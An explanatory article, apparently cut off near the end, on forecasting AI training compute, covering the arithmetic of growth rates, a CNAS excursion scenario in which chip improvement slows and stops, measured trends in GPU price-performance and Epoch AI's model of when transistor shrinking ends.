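# Limits on AI chip improvement and the slower-hardware scenario in compute forecasts

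## What goes into a forecast of AI training compute, and what is an excursion scenario?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The research group Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, a run that ended in 2022. Forecasters try to predict how much compute later frontier models, the largest and most capable of their time, will use. They often start by assuming that the computation AI chips deliver per dollar will keep growing at its historical rate. If chip progress slows, the same money will buy less training compute than those forecasts imply.

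In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) worked through that possibility for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and security policy. Scharre first extended the current trends in cost and compute, then reran the projection with chip improvement slowing from 2027 and stopping by 2035. This second kind of run is called an "excursion scenario". The growth rates below are those Scharre used in March 2024.

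### Operations and speed

FLOP measures an amount of computing work and is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. Multiplying a chip's speed in FLOP/s by the number of seconds it runs gives the work done in FLOP, just as multiplying kilometres per hour by hours gives kilometres.

Suppose a chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s but averages 40 percent of that in a training run, because it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs roughly 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. Ten thousand such chips would perform 3.1 × 10²⁵, about one and a half times the estimate for GPT-4. A developer who wants more training compute can therefore buy more chips, buy faster ones, run them for longer or keep them busier.

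### Why anyone forecasts it

People care about what AI models can do, and they forecast training compute because it has tracked those abilities fairly well. Researchers have found "scaling laws", empirical curves showing that a model's error on test data falls smoothly as developers increase the model's size, training data and training compute. Scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are noisier. Scharre cites work by David Owen of Epoch, who found in 2023 that language models' scores on single tasks varied a great deal, while their average scores across many tasks rose with scale along a fairly smooth S-shaped curve.

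Compute forecasts also have a practical use in regulation. Nobody can reliably predict what a frontier model will be able to do before it is trained, but its developer knows roughly how much compute the run will take, which makes compute attractive to regulators. In October 2023 the Biden administration required developers to notify the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A fixed threshold like this only makes sense with some idea of when developers will pass it and how many will do so.

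### The identity behind the forecasts

Nearly everything that follows rests on one equation:

training compute (FLOP) = dollars spent on chip time × computation per dollar (FLOP per dollar)

This is true by definition. For GPT-4, Scharre uses Epoch's estimate of $50 million for the final training run, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $30 million to $90 million. Dividing the run's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by $50 million gives about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. The $50 million excludes earlier runs and experiments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given a figure of $100 million, which may include them.

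The second term is in FLOP per dollar, but analysts usually measure chip progress as price-performance, the speed a dollar buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. To convert price-performance to FLOP per dollar, they multiply it by the number of seconds of useful work the chip does over its life. As long as chip lifetimes and utilisation stay about the same, the two quantities grow at the same rate, and forecasters can use one in place of the other. A longer training run counts in the equation as more dollars, since the developer pays for more chip time.

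Scharre writes the identity in terms of growth factors, with growth in compute equal to growth in spending times growth in hardware price-performance. If a developer triples its spending while chips come to deliver twice the performance per dollar, its training compute rises sixfold.

### How to add growth rates

Multiplying growth factors over many years is clumsy, so forecasters take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. The usual unit is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. A quantity that grows by 0.5 OOMs per year therefore grows tenfold every two years.

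Published trends often come as doubling times instead. Since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.301, the conversion is:

OOMs per year = 0.301 ÷ doubling time in years

or, equivalently, 3.61 divided by the doubling time in months. The same formula works backwards. Scharre's two starting measurements both came from Epoch researchers. Training compute for the largest models had been doubling every 7.0 months since 2015, and the price-performance of machine-learning chips had been doubling every 2.1 years. The calculation then runs as follows:

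1. Compute growth: 3.61 ÷ 7.0 = 0.516 OOMs per year.
2. Price-performance growth: 0.301 ÷ 2.1 = 0.143 OOMs per year.
3. Spending growth is what remains: 0.516 − 0.143 = 0.373 OOMs per year.
4. Back to a doubling time: 3.61 ÷ 0.373 = 9.7 months.

So on these figures, the cost of the largest training runs was doubling every 9.7 months. Subtracting the doubling times would give 25.2 − 7.0 = 18.2 months, which is wrong because only the growth rates can be added or subtracted.

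The first, second and fourth rows of the table are measured trends that Scharre collected, and the third and fifth are calculated from them.

| Quantity | Doubling time | OOMs per year | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, largest models | 7.0 months | 0.52 | 3.3 |
| Chip price-performance | 25.2 months | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| Training cost | 9.7 months | 0.37 | 2.4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, language models | 8.4 months | 0.43 | 2.7 |
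| Effective compute | 3.8 months | 0.95 | 8.8 |

Better chips account for 0.143 of the 0.516, or a bit over a quarter of the growth in compute, and rising budgets account for the rest. If chips stopped improving but spending kept growing at the same rate, training compute would double every 9.7 months instead of every 7.0. The shortfall would compound, from a factor of 1.4 after one year to about 27 after ten.

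The identity also helps check whether a trend can last. A 2018 estimate found that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than 1 OOM per year. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser projected that trend forward, assuming that computation per dollar doubled every two to four years. As Scharre recounts, they found that a training run would cost more than the US gross domestic product by 2026 or 2027. They concluded that the compute trend had to slow, and later data showed slower growth.

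### Nobody measured the growth in cost

The 9.7-month figure for cost growth is inferred by subtracting the chip trend from compute growth, while the other two figures are observed. Few developers publish what they spend on training, and Scharre states that cost growth "has not been directly measured".

Any error in the chip trend therefore causes an error in the opposite direction in the cost trend. If chips improved more slowly than Epoch measured, developers must have raised their spending faster to reach the compute they did. Scharre combines the uncertainty in the two inputs using the standard formula for independent errors (the square root of the sum of their squares) and gets a 95 percent interval of 7.3 to 13.5 months for the cost doubling. Spending more than triples each year at the shorter doubling time and grows by about 85 percent a year at the longer one.

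The result depends on which data go into the formula. Scharre took the method from Ben Cottier of Epoch, who did the same subtraction in January 2023 with the estimates available then and got 0.2 OOMs per year, a doubling about every 18 months. Within about a year, a newer dataset and a narrower focus on the largest models and on machine-learning chips nearly doubled the estimated rate. Cottier also tried a second method, based on the price-performance of the chips used to train each model. That seems better in principle, since developers do not all train on the newest chip as soon as it comes out, but it requires knowing which chips they used.

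In a forecast of slower chip progress, the split of compute growth between higher spending and better hardware determines how much growth is lost when hardware stops improving, and how soon spending reaches the limit of what a company can pay.

### Effective compute

Better training methods let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Scharre uses 2022 as the reference year and measures effective compute in "2022 FLOP equivalent".

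With efficiency doubling every 8.4 months, methods improve about sevenfold in two years. A 2024 training run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same size as GPT-4's, would then count as about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, because a developer using 2022 methods would have needed about seven times as many operations for the same result.

In logarithms, compute growth of 0.516 plus efficiency growth of 0.430 gives 0.946 OOMs per year, or nearly a factor of nine. Slower chips reduce only the compute term in this arithmetic, so a hardware slowdown looks milder in effective compute than in plain FLOP. But Scharre notes that researchers may depend on growing compute to find and test better methods, in which case algorithmic progress would slow too. Scarce compute could also push them to work harder on algorithms.

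Effective compute is the least certain quantity in the table. The 95 percent interval for the efficiency doubling time runs from 5.3 to 13 months, and estimates vary by field and method. One group found that the efficiency of image classifiers doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while another found a doubling time of about 9 months on the same benchmark.

### Baselines and excursions

A baseline projection extends current growth rates unchanged from a starting point. Scharre starts from GPT-4 in 2022. In Epoch's data, GPT-4 used about ten times as much compute as the typical large model of its time, so the projection is for the biggest model in any given year. Costs are in constant 2022 dollars.

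| Year | Cost of final training run | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $280 million | 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | 8.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2030 | $50 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 2033 | $600 billion | 1.0 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 2036 | $8 trillion | 3.5 × 10³² FLOP |

In the last row, a single training run would cost about a third of US GDP. Scharre does not expect that to happen and calls the trends unsustainable. The baseline is a reference point for comparing other runs of the forecast.

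An excursion scenario changes one or a few of the baseline's assumptions to show how they affect the forecast. Scharre uses excursions to limit chip improvement and to give spending tapered growth, meaning that its doubling time lengthens each year as costs approach what private companies can afford.

Scharre uses the word "excursion" without defining it. It probably comes from defence analysis, since Scharre worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense before CNAS, and American defence analysts use the term in this sense. For example, *The First Battle of the Next War*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, describes a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran 24 times. According to the study's text as reposted by The Republic of Agora (2023), the team built a "base scenario" from the most likely value of each key assumption, played it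 three times, and then varied the assumptions in "excursion cases" to see what happened. The term may be more working jargon than official vocabulary, since a U.S. Army glossary for analysts (2019), which draws on sources as late as March 2005, defines a study's base case but has no entry for "excursion".

An excursion scenario describes the path compute would follow under a certain condition, such as chips ceasing to improve on a given schedule. It is not a prediction that the condition will occur. Scharre presents the chip scenario as an example of "one plausible scenario" and attaches no probability to it. A reader can accept all of the arithmetic and still think the condition unlikely.

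A confidence interval is also no substitute for an excursion scenario. The 95 percent interval on the chip trend runs from 1.6 to 2.91 years per doubling, and it reflects only how precisely the data determine the past rate. Even at the slow end, chips would improve almost sevenfold per dollar between 2027 and 2035. The shaded bands around a baseline can therefore be wide and still leave out the case in which improvement slows and then stops.

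An excursion is harder to distinguish from a sensitivity test. The U.S. Army glossary defines sensitivity analysis as finding the extent to which changes in parameters, environment or assumptions change cost or effectiveness, which would include an excursion. In practice, the two differ in size and purpose. A sensitivity test usually varies a number within its margin of error to see whether the answer depends on it. In Scharre's tests, doubling the assumed starting cost of GPT-4 only doubles every later cost, whereas moving the growth rate across its interval produces 2030 costs ranging from $7 billion to $450 billion. An excursion replaces the trend with a different course of events, with a stated reason and dates.

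The two share a weakness, which Paul K. Davis of the research organisation RAND has described for military models. In *Exploratory Analysis*, Davis writes that analysts too often vary a few inputs "while pretending that other highly uncertain variables are known". He would rather run a model across a very large range of combined assumptions and look for the combinations that lead to good or bad outcomes. A single excursion tests only one of those combinations. Scharre's main hardware-limited projection also includes the taper in spending, so the gap between it and the baseline combines the effects of slower chips and tighter budgets. Separating those effects requires a run that changes only the chips.

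## How fast has the price-performance of AI chips improved?

To model a slowdown, a forecaster has to know how fast chips were improving before it. Scharre used a doubling of price-performance every 2.1 years. Other measurements of the doubling time range from about 1.7 to 2.5 years. Over ten years, a dollar would buy 16 times as much speed at the slow rate and almost 60 times as much at the fast one.

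The measurements disagree partly because researchers looked at different chips and years, and partly because they counted operations differently.

### Trends across the chips on the market

Most AI training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images that do many calculations in parallel. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI combined two older datasets to study 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021. They divided each chip's peak speed on 32-bit numbers by its price and fitted an exponential trend. In their fit, price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years.

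Price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs in the data that researchers had used to train well-known machine-learning models, and every 2.95 years for the best GPU of each month. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu did not put much weight on the faster figure. AI labs had been moving to better GPUs as their budgets grew, so the chips they used could improve faster than chips in general. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and considered 2 years too aggressive.

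Hobbhahn studied the question again in 2023 with Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos. According to ALLPCB, a website for electronics engineers, they found that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs and every 2.5 years for general-purpose GPUs. Scharre took the 2.1-year rate from this study, and the worry about changing purchases seems to apply to that rate too.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT, 2026) covers a narrower set of chips over a longer period, using data on 102 data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025. Speed on 16-bit numbers rose by 62 percent a year while launch prices rose by 15 percent, so 16-bit speed per dollar rose by about 41 percent a year (1.62 ÷ 1.15 = 1.41), doubling about every 2.0 years. Speed per dollar on 32-bit numbers rose by 31 percent a year, doubling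 about every 2.5 years.

The price data is the weak part of this dataset. NVIDIA usually announces no retail price for its top chips, and large buyers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of their per-dollar calculations.

The MIT group also objects to Epoch AI's method, arguing that its datasets give a lot of weight to chips that few people use and that it analyses tensor cores separately from a GPU's ordinary cores. Tensor cores are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which is most of what training a model involves. The MIT group pools the two types of core because they compete for the same space on the chip. The two groups' estimates of growth in 32-bit speed per dollar are close, at 31 and 30 percent a year, but their estimates for 16-bit speed per dollar are 41 and 30 percent.

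Pooling seems right for AI training, since developers train on tensor cores, but it also includes a one-time jump in the trend. NVIDIA added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. For GPUs from before 2016, the 16-bit series uses their 32-bit speed.

### What buyers got for their money

A trend across chip models gives a chip that sold poorly the same weight as one that sold in the millions. In 2026, Epoch AI published a measurement based on the chips people bought. It covers 24 models from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter Q, the formula is:

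performance per dollar (Q) = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

Here *i* stands for a chip model, "units" is the number sold in the quarter, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure also used in US export rules, is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long has the same TPP.

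The result is an average weighted by spending. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion on these chips. Of that, $32.0 billion went to NVIDIA's GB300, which delivered 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2023, at its 2025 price. Another $15.5 billion went to NVIDIA's GB200, which delivered 1.76 times, and only $1.6 billion went to Google's TPU v6e, which delivered 5.88 times. Across all the spending, a dollar bought about 2.3 times the performance it would have bought in H100s. The same calculation gives 0.9 times for the first quarter of 2023.

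The fitted trend is 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent.

| Source | Chips | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021, 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years |
| ALLPCB, relaying Epoch AI's 2023 study | Machine-learning GPUs | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025, 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
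| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same GPUs, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

I doubt the data in the table are good enough to show that progress has sped up. The interval around the newest estimate, 1.4 to 2.3 years, includes 2.1. Inflation also explains part of the gap. The MIT group did not adjust prices for inflation, and without that adjustment Epoch AI's rate falls from 49 to 45 percent.

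### Why the gains came in spurts

The 49 percent figure is an average over two periods. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year.

During the flat period, most spending went to the H100 and its close relative the H200, so average performance per dollar changed little. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, entered the data at the end of 2024 with about a fifth of spending, and its share grew to almost four-fifths a year later. In its first quarter on sale, the GB200, a Blackwell chip, offered nearly twice as much performance per dollar as the H100.

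The series therefore covers little more than one change of generation, and that change brought a large improvement. The previous change brought a much smaller one. In early 2023, a dollar spent on H100s bought only about 27 percent more performance than a dollar spent on the older A100. Epoch AI calculated its interval by resampling the 12 quarters, so the interval does not account for how the estimate would differ over a period that included a weaker generation.

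The price-performance of NVIDIA's chips improved faster from 2016 to 2020 than from 2020 to 2025. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has about 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times better per dollar, which over nine years is again 49 percent a year. But the GB300 is only about four times better per dollar than the A100 of 2020, so roughly a tenfold gain must have come in the four years between the P100 and the A100, when NVIDIA introduced tensor cores. From the A100 to the GB300, the rate was closer to 30 percent a year.

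Export controls also affected the average. NVIDIA designed the H20 mainly to comply with American limits on sales to China, and it delivers about a third of an H100's performance per dollar. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025, about a tenth of total spending, and almost nothing by the third. Some of the jump in 2025 came from the fall in sales of this deliberately weakened chip.

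### How the number format changes the rate

Chip designers can get more operations per second by using fewer bits for each number. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less memory, and halving the bits usually doubles the speed. The measured rate of price-performance improvement depends heavily on whether these gains count as progress.

The clearest example is NVIDIA's 2024 comparison, which showed a thousandfold gain in AI computing between the P100 of 2016 and the B200 of 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the P100 figure is 19 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. The B200 figure also assumes "sparsity", a feature that doubles a chip's peak speed if at least two of every four values are zero. The lower rows of this table remove those advantages one at a time, using the rule that speed doubles when the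 number of bits halves.

| How to count the B200 | Trillion operations per second | Gain over the P100 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit numbers, with sparsity | 20,000 | 1,050 times | 139% |
| 4-bit numbers, without sparsity | 10,000 | 530 times | 119% |
| 16-bit numbers, without sparsity | 2,500 | 130 times | 84% |

For the same two chips, speed doubled every 0.8 years by one measure and every 1.1 years by another. Extending the first rate assumes that number formats will keep getting shorter, but they are already down to four bits. These figures cover only speed, and accounting for the B200's higher price would lower all three rates.

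Price trends have shown the same problem. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that the price of a given GPU speed took 17 years to fall tenfold for 32-bit operations, 10 years for 16-bit operations and 5 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication with an addition. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu were sceptical of the fastest figure because AI Impacts had tracked only the best chips and used nine data points. In their own data, 16-bit price-performance doubled every 2.3 years, which was not significantly different from the 32-bit rate.

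One way to compare old and new chips is to measure them all in a single number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts only 32-bit speed per inflation-adjusted dollar. But developers now do much of their work in shorter formats, so the chart leaves out some of the speed they use.

Epoch AI's TPP unit cancels out the usual doubling in speed when number length is halved, but not any gain beyond that. NVIDIA's B300 runs about 3.1 times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so its TPP is about 56 percent higher when calculated from its 4-bit speed than from its 8-bit speed.

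### Which gains can be repeated

Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* attributes the long-run trend to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements, and designs specialised for AI. Shorter number formats and tensor cores brought further gains.

The 1,050-fold gain from the P100 to the B200 divides roughly into a factor of 4 from shorter number formats, a factor of 2 from sparsity, and a factor of about 130 from everything else. In orders of magnitude, these are 0.6, 0.3 and 2.1, so formats and sparsity account for about 30 percent of the gain. The remaining 2.1 includes denser transistors, better design, and other changes such as the B200's second die (piece of silicon). Outsiders can't easily separate these contributions because chip companies keep the details of their designs secret.

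Denser transistors and better designs are the repeatable part. A company that manages another round of either gets another gain. The other sources are more limited:

- **Fewer bits per number.** Each halving works once, and accuracy suffers as numbers get shorter.
- **Larger chips.** NVIDIA's dies are already close to the largest that manufacturing equipment can print, so Blackwell GPUs join two of them. This raises speed per chip more than speed per dollar, because the buyer is also paying for twice as much silicon.
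- **Lower seller margins.** A price cut raises price-performance without any change in technology, and a seller can only cut so far.

Some of the measured progress comes from falling prices. In Epoch AI's data, the H100 line's performance per dollar rose by 25 percent between early 2023 and the end of 2025, although Epoch AI used the same specifications throughout. The drop in price from $30,000 to $26,000 would have raised it by about 15 percent on its own. The rest came from inflation, which lowered the later price in real terms.

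Margins also complicate comparisons between companies. Epoch AI counts NVIDIA's chips at the price customers pay, which includes NVIDIA's profit. It counts Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, because in those years Google and Amazon built chips mainly for their own data centres and cloud customers. This difference explains some of the TPU v6e's large lead. If spending moved from NVIDIA's chips to Google's, average price-performance would rise, but the switch would provide only a one-time gain.

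The MIT group is "doubtful" that past trends will continue at the same rates, because many of the improvements came from short-term solutions such as lower precision and GPUs made of several dies.

### What speed per dollar leaves out

All of these trends measure a chip's peak speed per dollar of purchase price, but developers pay for a working system and care about how much training it completes.

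Memory is probably the largest omission. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and if they arrive too slowly, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and chip, grew by 23 percent a year while 16-bit speed grew by 62 percent. Per dollar, bandwidth improved by only about 8 percent a year and memory capacity by 9 percent, doubling every eight or nine years. For work limited by memory, price-performance has therefore improved far more slowly than the headline trend suggests.

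Connections between chips also matter, since a large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips. Chip prices often exclude the networking and the server around the chip. In a separate chart, Epoch AI accounted for this by dividing the price of a complete eight-GPU NVIDIA server by eight, but its 2026 measurement uses the price of the card or module alone.

Our World in Data leaves out the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings. The power rating of NVIDIA's top GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, but speed grew much faster. For the top GPUs, 16-bit speed per watt rose by 55 percent a year, compared with about 38 percent for speed per dollar. So for these chips, counting electricity would probably make progress look slightly faster, and the purchase price would be a growing share of the total cost of computing.

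Achieved speed is harder to measure than peak speed. Specification sheets list speeds at a clock rate that a chip can sustain only briefly, and performance on real work also depends on software and on how the machines are connected. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared two racks of NVIDIA chips running the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The newer GB300 is specified to have 1.5 times the memory and 4-bit speed of the GB200, with the same memory bandwidth. It produced up to 2.83 times as much output per chip, because the extra memory allowed the work to be divided more efficiently. The GB300 costs about 20 percent more to own and run, and in the middle of the tested range it produced 2.31 times as much output per dollar.

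In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index to capture effects like this. Inference means running a trained model. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) added memory and communication between chips to the usual FLOP/s comparison. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index rates a GB300 at about 25 times an H100 for agentic work, in which a model carries out long, multi-step tasks. The GB300's 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's. The index also rates a GB300 in a linked group of 72 at about 1.9 times a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same silicon.

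The effect is large enough to change estimates for the whole industry. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity measured in plain operations grew 2.6-fold.

The index models inference, where memory and communication are often the bottleneck. Training uses chips differently, so these results don't show that forecasts of training compute have underestimated chips by a factor of ten. The evidence for training is more modest. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, trained models up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. That is the manufacturer's best case, and without a price we can't use it to calculate improvement per dollar.

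### Prices in 2026

Epoch AI's price-performance series stops at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. The 49 percent rate therefore does not include any effect of the 2026 shortages.

Those shortages probably pushed prices up. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe a memory chip shortage, caused by demand from AI data centres, that was raising memory prices and could slow AI development. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) put the price of an AI chip at tens of thousands of dollars, with demand still exceeding supply. Sellers have little reason to lower their margins while chips are scarce.

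Epoch AI's method could miss part of such a change even once the sales data are complete. It assigns most chips the same price in every quarter, and it uses purchase prices although many developers rent. If the hourly rent for a chip rises by 20 percent, a developer gets 17 percent less computation per dollar from the same hardware. The effect on that developer's next training run is the same whether a shortage or slower engineering caused the loss.

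## When does the shrinking of transistors run out?

A transistor is a microscopic switch, and a chip does arithmetic by opening and closing billions of them. For decades, chipmakers have relied on shrinking transistors to fit more arithmetic circuits on the same piece of silicon. The shrinking has to end eventually because a silicon transistor can't be smaller than an atom.

In December 2022, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated when the shrinking of transistors would run out. In their model, described in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, GPUs stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Scharre took the dates for the CNAS slowdown from this model.

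### Predicting a GPU's speed from two numbers

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. They started with 21 features that might affect a GPU's speed and kept six, dropping those that had no clear causal link to speed, correlated weakly with it or changed erratically over time. They then compared combinations of the six using the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra variables.

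The best combination had only two variables. One is the number of cores, the units that do arithmetic side by side. The other is "process size", the figure in nanometres (nm) that names a manufacturing generation, or process node. The fitted equation is:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

FLOP/s here means peak speed on 32-bit numbers (FP32), without the tensor cores.

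NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 has 6,912 cores and comes from a 7 nm process, so the calculation is:

1. Cores: log₁₀(6,912) = 3.84, and 0.919 × 3.84 = 3.53.
2. Process size: log₁₀(7) = 0.845, and 0.397 × 0.845 = 0.34.
3. Total: 10.07 + 3.53 − 0.34 = 13.26.
4. Speed: 10^13.26, or about 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

NVIDIA rates the A100 at 1.95 × 10¹³, so the equation's estimate is about 7 percent too low. That's a good fit, but it's an easy test because the A100 dates from the period the data cover.

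In the regression, doubling the number of cores raises the predicted speed by 89 percent, while halving the process size raises it by only 32 percent. Shrinking still matters because smaller transistors make room for more cores. The two variables therefore move together, and the regression can't cleanly separate their effects. Epoch AI warns against reading the coefficients as causal.

### The two limits

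Hobbhahn and Besiroglu extended the trends in both variables and gave each a limit.

The forecasters treated 0.7 nm as a hard floor on process size because researchers built a prototype transistor in 2020 with a part about that thin. The forecasters thought shrinking would probably stop before that, so they drew the limit at random from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nm. About 97 percent of the distribution lies below 3 nm and almost none of it below 0.7 nm.

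Once transistors stop shrinking, a chip of a given size can't hold any more of them, but designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each. GPUs in the data had between 600,000 and 40 million transistors per core, and those used for large machine-learning experiments had at least about 2.4 million. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu guessed that the minimum for a good core lay between 600,000 and 2.4 million, and drew this limit at random too. A simulated GPU stops getting faster when it reaches this limit.

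Each projected curve therefore bends twice, but only slightly where shrinking ends. At the average rates in the data, core counts double every 2.7 years and process size halves every 4.8 years, so GPUs get about 34 percent faster each year. With process size fixed and core counts still rising, the equation gives about 27 percent a year. Growth stops only at the second bend, when designers can no longer reduce the number of transistors per core.

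### A thousand simulated futures

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the projection 1,000 times to get a range of dates. To model the fastest GPUs of each year, they used the trend in the smallest process sizes (the 5th percentile) and one of four trends in high core counts (the 80th, 85th, 90th or 95th percentile). They also drew new values for the two limits in each run. The median date was 2030 for the end of shrinking and 2033 for the end of all growth.

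The dates depend on which GPUs the trend describes, and the choice moves the projected end of performance growth by six years. For the median GPU, shrinking is projected to end in 2034 and growth in 2039, at a top speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That exceeds the ceiling projected for top GPUs, which is impossible because a typical GPU can't be faster than the fastest one. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem. Its best guess is that top GPUs had already become harder to improve while typical ones were still catching up, and it trusts the projection for top GPUs more.

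The model also assumes that transistors shrink at their historical rate until they reach the limit, then stop shrinking abruptly. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu note that progress could slow sooner, because research spending can't keep growing exponentially and new ideas are getting harder to find. They left out chips with several layers of circuits, which could delay the plateau, and accounted for heat only where their sources on transistor size had already done so.

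### Node names and physical sizes

The biggest weakness is the variable that stands for transistor size. A "2 nm" chip has no important part that measures 2 nm. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) calls the node names marketing and says they stopped matching real dimensions years ago. At the 2 nm node, called N2, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nm apart from centre to centre, and the closest wires are 22 nm apart. (The gate is the part that turns a transistor on and off.)

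Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledged that process size "seems to be a made-up term", but kept it because, in their data, it had closely followed the smallest real dimension of the transistor. However, the model compares process size with physical limits. That comparison requires an actual length, and a past correlation doesn't make process size one.

Those physical limits also concern different parts of the transistor. The 0.7 nm figure is the width of a fin, the thin wall of material that carries current in the type of transistor common since the mid-2010s. Other estimates that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu collected include 1.3 nm for the insulating layer under the gate and 3 nm for the length of the gate. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* cites an estimate of 4 to 5 nm for gate length, below which random heat would flip the switch. According to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*,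 industry engineers expected the channel under the gate to stop shrinking at about 12 nm, because the gate controls a shorter channel less well. The 12 nm and 0.7 nm limits can both be correct, but we can't tell from either which node name will be the last.

The plans of imec, a Belgian research organisation that works with most of the large chipmakers, show how far node names now differ from physical sizes. After N2, the names switch to ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A14 means "1.4 nm". The dates and dimensions below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Chips consist largely of standard blocks of logic called cells. The gate spacing multiplied by the cell height is a common measure of the area that logic takes up. The last two columns are calculated, one from that area and the other as if the node name were a real length.

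| Node | Expected | Gate spacing | Cell height | Density relative to N2 | Density if the name were a length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 | 8.2 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 | 16 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 | 44 |

Going by node names, chips reach the model's 0.7 nm floor in 2033 and fall below it with A5. The gates are still 42 nm apart at that point, and density keeps rising slowly because the cells get shorter, so crossing the floor doesn't mean reaching a physical limit.

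Transistor density would have been a better variable for the model. It measures how many transistors fit on a chip, which limits the number of cores, and figures are available for many past nodes.

### What chipmakers plan to build

On imec's roadmap, logic density rises 3.2-fold from 2026 to 2038. That's about 10 percent a year, or a doubling every seven years. According to Wccftech, a hardware news site, imec's figure for density growth from 1998 to 2010 was 50 percent a year.

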